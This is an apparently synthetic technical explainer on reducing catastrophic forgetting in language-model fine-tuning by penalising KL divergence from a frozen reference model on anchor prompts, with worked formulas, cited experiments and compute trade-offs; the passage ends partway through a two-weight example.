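# Limiting forgetting by penalising divergence from a reference model on anchor prompts

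## Forgetting, token distributions and the idea of a reference model

When a neural network learns one task and then trains on another, it often gets worse at the first. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities or behaviours catastrophic forgetting, or simply forgetting. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, cites reports of it from 1989 and 1990. Forgetting matters for today's language models because developers train them in stages. A company may train a general model further on medical notes or computer code, and each stage can damage what the model learned earlier.

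One remedy for forgetting is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before the new training stage. During that stage, both versions process the same chosen prompts, and the new version is penalised wherever its predictions differ from the copy's.

### The token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a text, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

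probability of token v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the token distribution, which contains the probability the model gives to every possible next token after that text. For OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), it consists of 50,257 numbers that add up to one. To produce an answer, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

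Two versions of a model can give the same most likely answer but have different token distributions. Comparing the distributions therefore reveals changes that comparing the answers would miss, such as a fall in the probability of a correct answer from 95% to 60%.

### Why narrow training changes unrelated answers

A model first learns its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, by training to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. *LoRA* (2021) reports that this cuts the number of trainable weights 10,000-fold on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Switching off the added matrices restores the original model exactly. With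 the matrices on, the token distribution can still change on any prompt, so LoRA does not rule out forgetting.

The last layer of the network is the easiest place to see why. By the time a prompt x reaches it, the network has turned the prompt into a list of numbers, the feature vector h(x). The layer computes the logit of token v as the dot product of h(x) with a list of weights w_v that belongs to that token. One ordinary training step on prompt x changes w_v by η(y_v − q_v)h(x), where η is the step size, q_v is the probability the model gave to v, and y_v is 1 if v was the right token and 0 otherwise. The logit of v on some unrelated prompt x′ then moves too, by

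η (y_v − q_v) h(x) · h(x′)

Unless the prediction was already perfect, this is zero only when the two feature vectors are at right angles. Prompts on quite different subjects still share a language, a grammar and often a format, so their features overlap, and training on one changes the output for the other. In the deeper layers, the features themselves also shift. The ordinary training loss does not prevent any of this, because it contains only the new examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the same explanation for the whole network: training on the new task alters weights that the old task depended on.

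The damage can be severe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model followed written instructions through city streets. The researchers fine-tuned the model on routes where it had to give its moves as compass directions, then tested it on routes where the moves were left and right. Accuracy per step fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning on the same task, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts, raised accuracy to 91.8%. How much a model loses therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

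### Measuring the change

The usual measure of how far one token distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same tokens,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

For each token one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms with p as the weights. Suppose that after some question only two tokens are possible, "No" and "Yes". The earlier model p gives them 0.9 and 0.1. After fine-tuning, the model q gives them 0.5 each. Then

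KL(p‖q) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm and in bits when computed with logarithms to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is also asymmetric. Swapping p and q in the example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. For this reason KL divergence is not a true distance, as Lambert points out, although practitioners often call it one. The choice between the forward KL, KL(p‖q), and the reverse KL, KL(q‖p), affects which kinds of change incur the largest penalty.

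The frozen copy is the reference model, written p, and the model in training is the current model, written q. The training program compares them on a set of anchor prompts, which need no correct answers because the reference model's token distribution serves as the target. The program averages the divergence over the anchor prompts, multiplies the average by a number λ and adds the product to the loss for the new task. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty, while a very large λ keeps the current model's token distributions on the anchor prompts almost unchanged and may prevent it from learning the new task.

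### Weights, old data or outputs

Remedies for forgetting fall broadly into three families. Some hold the weights near their old values. Others rely on replay: they mix old examples, or text generated to stand in for them, into the new training. The reference-model penalty belongs to a family that leaves the weights free to move and holds the outputs steady on selected inputs. (Michel divides the field differently, and counts networks that grow new parts for each task as a family of their own.)

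The best-known way of holding weights is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. It adds this sum to the loss for the new task:

Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value that weight i had after the old task, and F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the old task's predictions depend on that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly where F_i is larger. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the image pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Plain training ruined performance on the earlier tasks. Pulling equally hard on all weights reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task properly. Scaling the pull by F_i let the network remember the earlier tasks and learn the new one. A replication by Loke, Quadri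 and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly slower learning of new tasks.

Replay is the most direct remedy when the old data are available. According to Lambert, OpenAI used a form of it for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, mixing ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning to recover performance lost on public benchmarks. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the store of examples grows with the number of tasks. The old data are also often unavailable, since a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model usually has its weights but not its training data.

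The argument for constraining outputs instead of weights is that only the outputs matter to a user. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, note that the exact values of the weights mean little. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can move the weights a long way without changing any output. Even small changes to the weights can still change the predictions. The argument is persuasive, but Pan and colleagues concede that earlier output-based methods had not consistently beaten weight-based ones. They also note the drawback that someone has to choose old inputs for the network to process throughout the new training.

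### From distillation to the penalty in reinforcement learning

The technique of training one network to match another's output probabilities is older than its use against forgetting. It is usually called distillation, after *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Hinton and colleagues wanted a small network that behaves like a large one. They ran the large network on a "transfer set", which could be its original training data or unlabelled examples, and trained the small network to reproduce the large network's probabilities for every class, including the wrong ones. The small probabilities on wrong classes carry information, and can show, for example, whether a particular handwritten 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7. To give these probabilities more influence, Hinton and colleagues divided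 all logits by a temperature above one before the softmax, which flattens the distribution.

On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when the large network's probabilities were added as targets. In a test more relevant to anchor prompts, the researchers removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the small network was never trained on one. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. With only 7s and 8s in the transfer set, its error rate over all digits was 47.3%, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction. Agreement on some inputs can therefore extend to inputs left out of training, but less so when the selection is narrow.

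In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used distillation to keep a network close to its own earlier outputs. Before training an image classifier on a new task, they ran it on the new task's images and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old task's labels. During training they penalised departures from those probabilities, with a weight λ that controlled the trade-off between old and new performance. This is a training-input penalty: it uses only the new task's inputs and needs no old images, but its success depends on how much the new inputs have in common with the old ones. When a network trained on photographs of scenes then learned bird species, plain fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on scenes by 8.4 percentage points. The drop was 3.8 points with the penalty and 1.5 with joint training, which replays the old images.

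The penalty helped less when the new task was classifying handwritten digits. A network's accuracy on everyday objects fell from 57.1% to 47.0% after plain fine-tuning on digits and to 49.8% with the penalty, so the penalty prevented just over a quarter of the loss. Pictures of digits reveal very little about how a network classifies dogs and cars. Li and Hoiem also tried penalising the distance the weights had moved, treating all weights equally, and this did worse than matching the outputs. They did not include elastic weight consolidation in that comparison, so the result is evidence against only the simplest kind of weight penalty.

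Later work again used inputs from the old tasks, but kept only a few of them. In *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues (2019) selected a small set of old inputs to represent each task and stored a probability distribution over the values of the task's function at those inputs. While the network learned later tasks, a KL term penalised it when its features no longer fitted the stored distribution. Pan and colleagues compared the network's old and new function values at what they called memorable examples. To choose these, they ranked old examples by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which takes little compute, and kept the top few. These tend to be hard cases near the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the network can change the predicted class. Their method outperformed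 that of Titsias and colleagues, though the two methods differed in more than the choice of examples.

The idea of a reference model also developed separately in reinforcement learning. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on real music to compose melodies and kept a fixed copy of it. They then rewarded the network for following rules of music theory and penalised the KL divergence of its next-note distribution from the copy's, computed along the melodies the network composed. The penalty was explicitly meant to stop the rewards from overwriting what the network had learned from real music.

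Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to large language models, in an early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pieces of text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a version of GPT-2 trained to earn high scores from it. From each score the researchers subtracted

β ln( q(y|x) / p(y|x) )

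where x is the prompt, y is the continuation that the current model has just produced, and p is the model before reinforcement learning. The number β does the work of λ, and the average of the logarithm over many continuations is the reverse KL. In one experiment they aimed for a divergence of 8 nats over continuations of 24 tokens. That is a third of a nat per token, about as large as the change in the "No" and "Yes" example. Protection of unrelated abilities was not among the purposes they listed. They wanted to keep the text varied and coherent, and to keep the model from moving into territory where the reward model's scores meant nothing.

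Lambert says this is still the most popular form of regularisation in such training in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, also gives the reward model's errors as the reason for it, and says the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty compares the two models on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, each followed by text the current model generated. It leaves out every other prompt, however far the model's answer to it has moved. Anchor prompts can cover such a prompt if someone thinks to include it.

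## The anchor penalty, step by step

The anchor penalty is one extra term in the training loss. Take N anchor prompts, x_1 to x_N, and pair each prompt x_i with an answer y_i that is T_i tokens long. At every position in the answer, the reference model p and the current model q each give a token distribution for the next token. The full loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ × (1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t KL( p(· | x_i, y_i,<t) ‖ q(· | x_i, y_i,<t) )

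θ is the current model's weights, y_i,<t is the first t − 1 tokens of the answer, and the dot stands for every possible next token. L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, usually the average of −ln q over the correct tokens. The formula uses the forward KL, but another divergence could replace it.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Language Models Under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, train language models with this kind of loss. So do Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, although most of their anchor texts have no prompt. Small differences between implementations matter when comparing them. For example, some sum the divergences over the tokens of an answer instead of averaging them. For a 200-token answer, the sum is 200 times the average, so the same λ acts 200 times as strongly.

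### One training step

Before training starts, the program copies the model, freezes the copy and collects an answer for each anchor prompt. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of new-task examples and compute L_new.
2. Draw a small batch of anchor prompts with their answers.
3. Run the reference model on this anchor text and keep its token distributions as fixed numbers.
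4. Run the current model on exactly the same text.
5. Compute the divergence at every answer position, average, multiply by λ and add the result to L_new.
6. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to the current model's weights, and update those weights.

Both models process the same text, so any difference between their distributions comes from their weights. The comparison also takes little compute per token. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, computes its distributions for all positions of an existing text in a single pass, so one 200-token answer gives 200 comparisons.

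Li and colleagues repeat this over a series of tasks. In most experiments, they keep 64 prompts from each old task and none of the old answers. At the start of a new task, they freeze a copy of the model, have it generate one answer per prompt, and reuse those answers for all 1,000 updates, drawing evenly from the old tasks. When the task ends, they delete the frozen copy and its answers, and add 64 prompts from the new task to the stored set.

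At the first step, the current model and the reference model are the same, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. For the forward KL, the derivative with respect to the current model's logit for token v is q_v − p_v, where q is the current model's distribution and p is the reference's, and this is zero when the two distributions agree. The first update is the same as in plain fine-tuning, and the penalty affects updates only after the model has moved away from the reference.

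The pull is also weak when the model has moved only a little. Suppose the reference model gives "No" a probability of 0.90 and "Yes" 0.10. If the current model's probability for "No" falls to 0.89, the penalty is 0.0005 nats. At 0.88 it is 0.0020 nats, almost four times as much for twice the movement. Training tends to settle where the push from the new task balances λ times the pull from the anchors. At that point the model has always moved a little, unless the new task did not disturb the anchors at all. With a high learning rate, the first few updates can also carry the model well past the balance point before the penalty brings it back.

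### Which positions to compare

A prompt on its own gives one comparison, at the first token of the answer. That is enough when the answer is yes or no, or a multiple-choice letter. For longer answers it can miss almost all of the difference between the two models, since both may begin with "The" and then continue differently.

To compare later positions, the program needs an answer for both models to process. This can be stored text, such as the human-written answer in an old training example. The reference model need not have written the answer, because it can compute a token distribution after any text. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They did not have Llama's training data, so they computed the divergence on text from the training set of a different model, OLMo 3. The penalty still prevented almost all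 the forgetting they measured.

The reference model can also generate the answers, as Li and colleagues have it do. The penalty then compares the two models on text that the reference model would itself produce, which is where its behaviour most needs protection. Marek and colleagues, and Bansal and Sanghavi in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2026), leave out the prompt as well. They give the reference model only a start-of-text marker and let it continue. Llama's continuations included the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. How well any such selection represents the behaviour to be kept is a separate problem.

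The last option is to let the current model generate the answers, as Ziegler and colleagues do in their reinforcement learning. The penalty can then compare the two models on text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. For example, if fine-tuning has taught the current model to end its answers with an advertisement, its own answers will include the advertisement, while stored answers may never reach the point where it would begin.

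This option takes more computation, because the program has to keep generating new answers as the model changes. The gradient is also harder to compute. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it has two parts. One part adjusts the token distribution after each partial answer, and the other adjusts how often the model reaches that partial answer. A program that treats the generated text as fixed and differentiates only the token-level divergences omits the second part. This problem does not arise when the answers come from the reference model, because its probabilities stay fixed during training.

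### From single tokens to whole answers

Users see whole answers, so the relevant divergence is between the two models' distributions over whole answers. No program can compute it by listing every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows 16 billion answers of two tokens. The chain rule for KL divergence avoids this by expressing the divergence in terms of distributions over single tokens.

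The argument takes three lines. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio p(y|x)/q(y|x) is a sum with one term per token. The forward KL of whole answers is the average of that logarithm over answers sampled from p. For the term at position t, averaging over the next token alone gives the forward KL of the two token distributions at that point, which leaves only an average over the preceding text:

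KL( p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) ) = Σ_t E[ KL( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ q(· | x, y_<t) ) ], with y_<t sampled from p

On the left, the dot stands for every possible whole answer. The marker that ends an answer counts as a token, so the formula covers answers of different lengths. Li and colleagues prove this identity in their appendix, and Amini and colleagues take it from earlier work by Malagutti and others. Because of this identity, one can get an unbiased estimate of the forward KL of whole answers by sampling answers from the reference model, adding up the token-level forward KL along each, and averaging over the answers.

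A cruder estimate averages ln(p/q) over only the sampled tokens. It is also unbiased, but it can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. Amini and colleagues prove that summing over the full vocabulary at each position never gives a higher variance than the crude estimate. They tested both estimates on a version of GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. Both averaged 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the crude estimate and 0.11 for the full sum. The fine-tuned model generated the text in that test, but the same reasoning holds when the reference model generates it. The full sum adds little computation because the model computes all those probabilities anyway.

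The identity requires sampled answers, but many programs use greedy answers, which take the most likely token every time. Suppose the reference model begins a greeting with "Hello" 60% of the time and "Hi" 40% of the time, and the current model does the same. After "Hello", the two models agree. After "Hi", they differ as in the earlier "No" and "Yes" example, by 0.368 nats, so the divergence between whole answers is 0.4 × 0.368 ≈ 0.147 nats. The greedy answer always begins with "Hello", so a penalty computed along it is zero, and it would stay zero however much the current model changed what it does after "Hi".

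Li and colleagues used greedy answers in their experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3 models so that every method they compared had the same text. They acknowledge that this replaces random sampling error with a bias towards one likely path. The exact identity therefore does not cover their Qwen3 results, although the penalty still constrains the model along the paths it visits.

Other common choices also break the identity, though less badly. Dividing by the length of the answer, as in the loss above, gives a token in a 10-token answer 20 times the weight of a token in a 200-token answer. Bansal and Sanghavi sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so their texts leave out the least likely continuations. Changing the sampling temperature has a similar effect, but it made little difference in their tests. Across temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2, a small model's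 average score on its old tasks stayed between 26.9 and 27.4, compared with 23.6 after plain fine-tuning.

### Separate anchors or the new task's own inputs

Much of the published work on fine-tuning with a KL penalty computes the divergence on the new training examples, as Li and Hoiem did with images, rather than on separate anchor prompts. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) and *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) both use this approach. It is convenient because the program has already loaded the text and run the current model on it, but it penalises changes to the same predictions that the new task is supposed to change.

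A short calculation shows how strong the conflict can be. Consider one position in a new example where the correct token is y*. With the forward KL, the new-task loss and the penalty at that position are together smallest when

q(y*) = (1 + λ p(y*)) / (1 + λ)

If the old model gave the correct token a probability of 0.02, the best value for the new model is 0.91 at λ = 0.1, 0.51 at λ = 1 and 0.11 at λ = 10. A larger model or longer training does not raise this ceiling, because the penalty is part of the target. (The papers by Riemer and colleagues and on task adaptation use the reverse KL, for which the formula is different but the conflict is the same.)

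*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports that the gradients of the task loss and of a KL penalty towards a fixed base model often conflict, which makes training slow or unstable. Bansal and Sanghavi found something similar with replayed text. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small open model, on mathematics problems, and in one variant they added the old model's answers to the same problems. Each problem then had two competing answers, and the old model's were mostly wrong. Accuracy on a test of school mathematics was 19.7%, compared with 29.5% after plain fine-tuning. When the added text was generated without a prompt, accuracy was 29.3%, and the model kept more of its earlier abilities. When they fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical questions, adding the old model's answers lowered the average medical score only from 48.1% to 46.9%, perhaps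 because more of those answers were right.

A training-input penalty can also improve performance on the new task. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) applies one at every token position while teaching models about electronic circuits. It reports that this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.71 percentage points for a model with 32 billion weights, and by more for models with 7 billion. The paper's explanation is that the model needs its earlier knowledge for the new task, so less forgetting means more knowledge in total. This is plausible when the new material builds on the old, but less so when the new task is to replace old answers with different ones.

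Separate anchor prompts avoid the direct conflict because the penalty acts on one set of inputs and the new-task loss on another. A sufficiently flexible model could in principle satisfy both completely, and Marek and colleagues argue that large models with spare capacity can do roughly this. But they also found that a model with only 6 million weights, trained on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, could not reach a low loss on English and Spanish together, and improving on one language made it worse at the other. The conflict also returns if the anchor prompts include one whose answer the new task is meant to change, because the penalty then preserves the behaviour that the developer wants to remove.

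An agent-training experiment shows that separate anchors can preserve skills that the training inputs don't cover. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to act in tasks such as customer service, and also used it in supporting roles, such as revising a poor action after reading a criticism of it. They never trained the model directly for revision and relied on instructions in the prompt. As training continued, the model became worse at following these instructions, and in every run the score eventually fell to zero. A KL penalty towards the initial model, computed on the prompts for two of the supporting roles, prevented the collapse. It did not improve the final result much, because longer training brought little extra benefit. Hong and colleagues left the penalty out of their standard method and stopped training earlier.

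### Soft targets or replayed text

Anchor answers can also serve as ordinary training examples. The program then trains the current model to predict the tokens in each answer, without using the reference model's probabilities. This is replay with hard targets, where each position has one correct token. The anchor penalty instead uses soft targets, meaning the reference model's whole distribution over tokens.

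If the reference model generated the text by sampling, penalising the forward KL of whole answers and training on that text have the same gradient on average. The forward KL is the average of ln p(y|x) − ln q(y|x), and the first term does not depend on the weights in training. The remaining term, the average of −ln q(y|x), is the ordinary loss on sampled answers. Bansal and Sanghavi base their method on this step, adding generated text to the training data without computing a divergence.

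Hard targets give a noisier gradient than soft targets. Suppose the current model still matches the reference, and both give "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1. With soft targets the gradient is exactly zero. With hard targets, on average nine samples in ten are "No", each giving a gradient of −0.1 on the logit of "No", and one is "Yes", giving +0.9. These cancel on average, but no single sample gives zero, so replay keeps updating a model that needs no correction. A large batch averages out most of this noise, but a small one does not. Marek and colleagues found that soft targets prevented more forgetting, and they attribute the difference to this noise combined with small batches.

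Hard targets are biased when the answers are generated greedily. If the text always contains "No", hard targets push its probability from 0.9 towards 1, and no other samples offset this. With soft targets, the same text still gives a target of 0.9. Li and colleagues found an advantage for soft targets when both methods used the same generated answers in the same order. But they generated those answers at temperature zero, which makes the choice of tokens deterministic. The advantage therefore combines the effects of lower noise and of removing the bias, and their experiment does not show how much each contributes.

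The gap between ordinary training and the KL penalty is widest when the text comes from an unrelated source. In the Verilog experiment, ordinary training on the OLMo text made Llama forget more than it did with no replay. Marek and colleagues say this is probably because the model had to learn a second new body of text. The KL penalty penalises only changes in the model's predictions on that text, so it does not matter who wrote it.

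Hard targets still have practical advantages. Training on them requires neither the reference model nor its stored probabilities, and ordinary fine-tuning software works without changes. In one experiment aimed at speed, Marek and colleagues put new and replayed texts in the same batch and computed a single loss.

### Compute and storage

An update in plain fine-tuning needs one forward pass, which computes the predictions, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The reference model adds a forward pass but no backward pass. Riemer and colleagues assume that both kinds of pass take the same compute, so they estimate that a training-input penalty multiplies the compute by 1.5. Separate anchors also require the current model to process extra text, so the added compute depends on the size of the anchor batch. Marek and colleagues usually made it a quarter of the size of the new-task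 batch, which on the same assumptions multiplies the compute by about 1.4. Generating the answers takes further compute and is slow because the model has to produce tokens one after another, but the program does it only once if the reference model stays frozen.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle. A frozen copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight. LoRA avoids the need for this copy, because the program can switch the added matrices off whenever it needs the reference model's distributions. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, the added matrices were less than 0.5% of the size of the original model. Once the first added matrix has changed a layer's output, all later layers receive different inputs in the two passes and have to run twice, so the paper's claim that the extra compute is also small is harder to accept. Switching the matrices off recovers only the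 model that LoRA started from. If the behaviour to be protected came from an earlier set of LoRA matrices, the program must keep those as well.

Another way to save memory is to run the reference model once, store its distributions and delete it. This works when the reference model is frozen and the anchor text does not change. Li and colleagues did so in one experiment with 50 stored prompts. For larger sets the files become very big. Take 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000:

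1,000 × 200 × 128,000 × 2 bytes = 51.2 GB

That is about three times the size of the 8-billion-weight model the files replace. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing the distributions for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary.

Storing only the top 50 tokens at each position, with 6 bytes for each token's identity and probability, shrinks the 51 GB to 60 MB, but it gives the KL penalty the wrong target. If the stored tokens hold a total probability S, the gradient on the logit of a stored token v is S q_v − p_v, as Anshumann and colleagues show. This gradient is zero at q_v = p_v/S, which is above the reference model's value p_v, and every token missing from the list has a target of zero. If S is 0.9, each stored token's target is about 11% too high. This is especially a problem for an anchor penalty, because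 the gradient is no longer zero at the start of training, so the penalty pushes the model away from the reference even before the new task has changed anything.

A simple fix is to combine all the missing tokens into one "ghost token" and compare its total probability in the two models. This restores a zero gradient when the models agree, but it doesn't penalise changes in how that total is divided among the missing tokens. Anshumann and colleagues instead stored a random sample of tokens, drawn according to the reference model's probabilities. On average, this reproduces the full distribution, including its rare tokens.

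They tested the methods by training a small model from scratch to imitate a larger one. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, random sampling reached the same loss as the full distribution, 2.75. Using only the top 12 tokens gave 2.87, worse than the 2.81 from training without the larger model's probabilities. Anchor penalties are a different use, and random sampling brings back some of the noise of hard targets. But the bias from using only the top tokens is mathematical, so it applies to anchor penalties too.

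### Choosing λ

No theory gives the right value of λ in advance. Li and colleagues set it to 1 in all their experiments, Marek and colleagues used 10 when they wanted to minimise forgetting, and Riemer and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1. These values are not directly comparable, because the penalty's scale depends on whether the program sums or averages the KL over tokens, on the direction of the KL, and on which inputs the program uses.

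The usual method is to try several values, each about ten times the last, and measure both old and new abilities. Riemer and colleagues did this with training-input penalties on four Qwen2.5 models that had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on five writing tasks, one at a time, with 1,000 examples per task. They measured forgetting as the fall in the average score on six general benchmarks, and learning as the rise in a score for similarity to the desired answers. The averages over all models and tasks were:

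| λ | Fall in general score (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

A λ of 0.001 was better than no penalty on both measures. Above that, larger values reduced both forgetting and learning, so the best choice depends on how much each matters to the developer. With separate anchors, the penalty should reduce learning less, since it does not act on the new examples themselves, but the tradeoff remains. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, a strong penalty kept small, heavily trained models from ever reaching the target loss on the new task.

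Instead of fixing λ, a developer can set a target for the divergence and adjust λ during training to stay near it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some of their reinforcement learning runs, raising the penalty's weight when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. A target in nats is easier to interpret than a value of λ, but someone still has to decide how many nats of change to the old behaviour are acceptable.

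## Why limiting divergence should limit forgetting, and how closely the two are linked

The argument for an anchor penalty has three premises:

1. Two models with similar token distributions on a prompt behave similarly on it.
2. A penalty that holds the model steady on the anchor prompts also holds it steady on other prompts.
3. A model whose token distributions have moved less has lost less of its ability.

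None of these holds without conditions, and ordinary fine-tuning often fails to meet them.

### Similar distributions and similar behaviour

A behaviour here means any property that an answer either has or lacks, such as refusing a request or containing a program that runs. For each behaviour, one can compare how often the reference model and the current model show it in answers to the same prompt. The largest such difference, over all possible behaviours, is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers:

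TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in terms of the KL divergence, measured in nats:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p‖q) / 2 )

If the reference model shows any given behaviour with frequency a and the current model shows it with frequency b, the KL divergence between their whole answers is at least 2(a − b)². This is because sorting answers by whether they show the behaviour discards information, which cannot increase the divergence, and the bound holds for the two outcomes that remain. In the earlier example, where the probability of "No" fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the actual change is 40 percentage points and the maximum consistent with the inequality is 43.

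If the divergence over whole answers is 0.01 nats, the frequency of any behaviour can change by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. A model that refused a dangerous request 90% of the time would still refuse it at least about 83% of the time.

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is a much weaker condition. By the chain rule, it adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token answer. Pinsker's inequality then allows a change of 100 percentage points, which is no restriction. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), is tighter for large divergences but still allows 93 points. To guarantee a change of at most 7 points for 200-token answers, the average divergence would have to be at most 0.00005 nats per token. The target that Ziegler and colleagues set in reinforcement learning, a third of a nat per token, was more than 6,000 times as large.

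A small average divergence per token can hide a large change in behaviour. Suppose the first token of the answer decides whether the model refuses, and the two models agree on everything after it. If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 8%, the divergence at the first token is about 2 nats. Averaged over 200 tokens, that is only 0.01 nats per token, which looks like almost no change. The same 2 nats could also come from many small changes of wording, such as "can't" for "cannot", that leave the refusal rate where it was. The divergence therefore gives only an upper limit on how much behaviour has changed.

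Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, apply the same reasoning to a model's average score on an old task. If scores can differ by at most B, answers have at most H tokens and the average token-level forward KL is D, then the average score changes by at most

B √( H D / 2 )

For a score between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, D must be at most 0.000025 nats to guarantee a loss of no more than 5 points. The bound also requires prompts from the old task and answers from the old model. Anchor prompts with answers sampled from the reference model meet these conditions if the prompts represent the old task well.

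Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over prompts. An average of 0.01 nats per answer could come from a divergence of 1 nat on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest. A behaviour that matters only on rare prompts could therefore change a lot while the average stayed low.

### From the anchor prompts to other prompts

The anchor penalty acts on other prompts only through the weights. When the weights change by a small amount Δ, the KL divergence on a given prompt is approximately

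KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij Δ_i Δ_j

or ½ ΔᵀFΔ in matrix notation. F is the Fisher information matrix for that prompt. To compute F_ij, one takes the slope of ln p(v) with respect to weight i, multiplies it by the slope with respect to weight j, and averages the product over tokens v drawn from the reference model. The formula has no term proportional to Δ itself, because the divergence is at its minimum when Δ is zero. This is why twice the movement gave about four times the penalty in the earlier example.

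Averaging F over all anchor prompts gives a matrix F_A, and for small changes the anchor penalty is roughly (λ/2) ΔᵀF_AΔ. This penalises moving the weights in directions that would change the token distributions on the anchors, and does not penalise moving them in other directions. The penalty also helps protect another prompt if the directions that would change its token distributions would change those on the anchors too.

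Elastic weight consolidation simplifies this formula by keeping only the diagonal terms F_ii, so it ignores how changes in two weights combine. It also computes these terms once, from the old task's data, and treats the penalty as quadratic however far the weights move. An anchor penalty needs neither simplification because it measures the actual divergence at every step. Luo and colleagues also point out that elastic weight consolidation estimates the slopes from the correct labels in the old data, whereas the expansion of the KL divergence averages over the old model's own outputs.

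Riemer and colleagues interpret the expansion in Bayesian terms. In this interpretation, a KL penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the old weights, which expresses the belief that the best weights lie near them. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the Fisher matrix is large and wide where it is small.

#### An example with two weights

A model with two weights can show how an anchor can help one prompt and harm another. Let its output for a prompt with features (a, b) be w₁a + w₂b. The new task is to raise the output for the prompt (1, 1) by 2, so w₁ + w₂ must rise by 2. Plain gradient descent achieves this with the smallest possible update, adding 1 to each weight.

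Now add the anchor prompt (1, 0), whose output is simply w₁. A very strong penalty keeps w₁ fixed, so w₂ has to supply the whole increase and the update becomes (0, 2). The outputs change as follows:

| Prompt | Change without the penalty | Change with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the anchor | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
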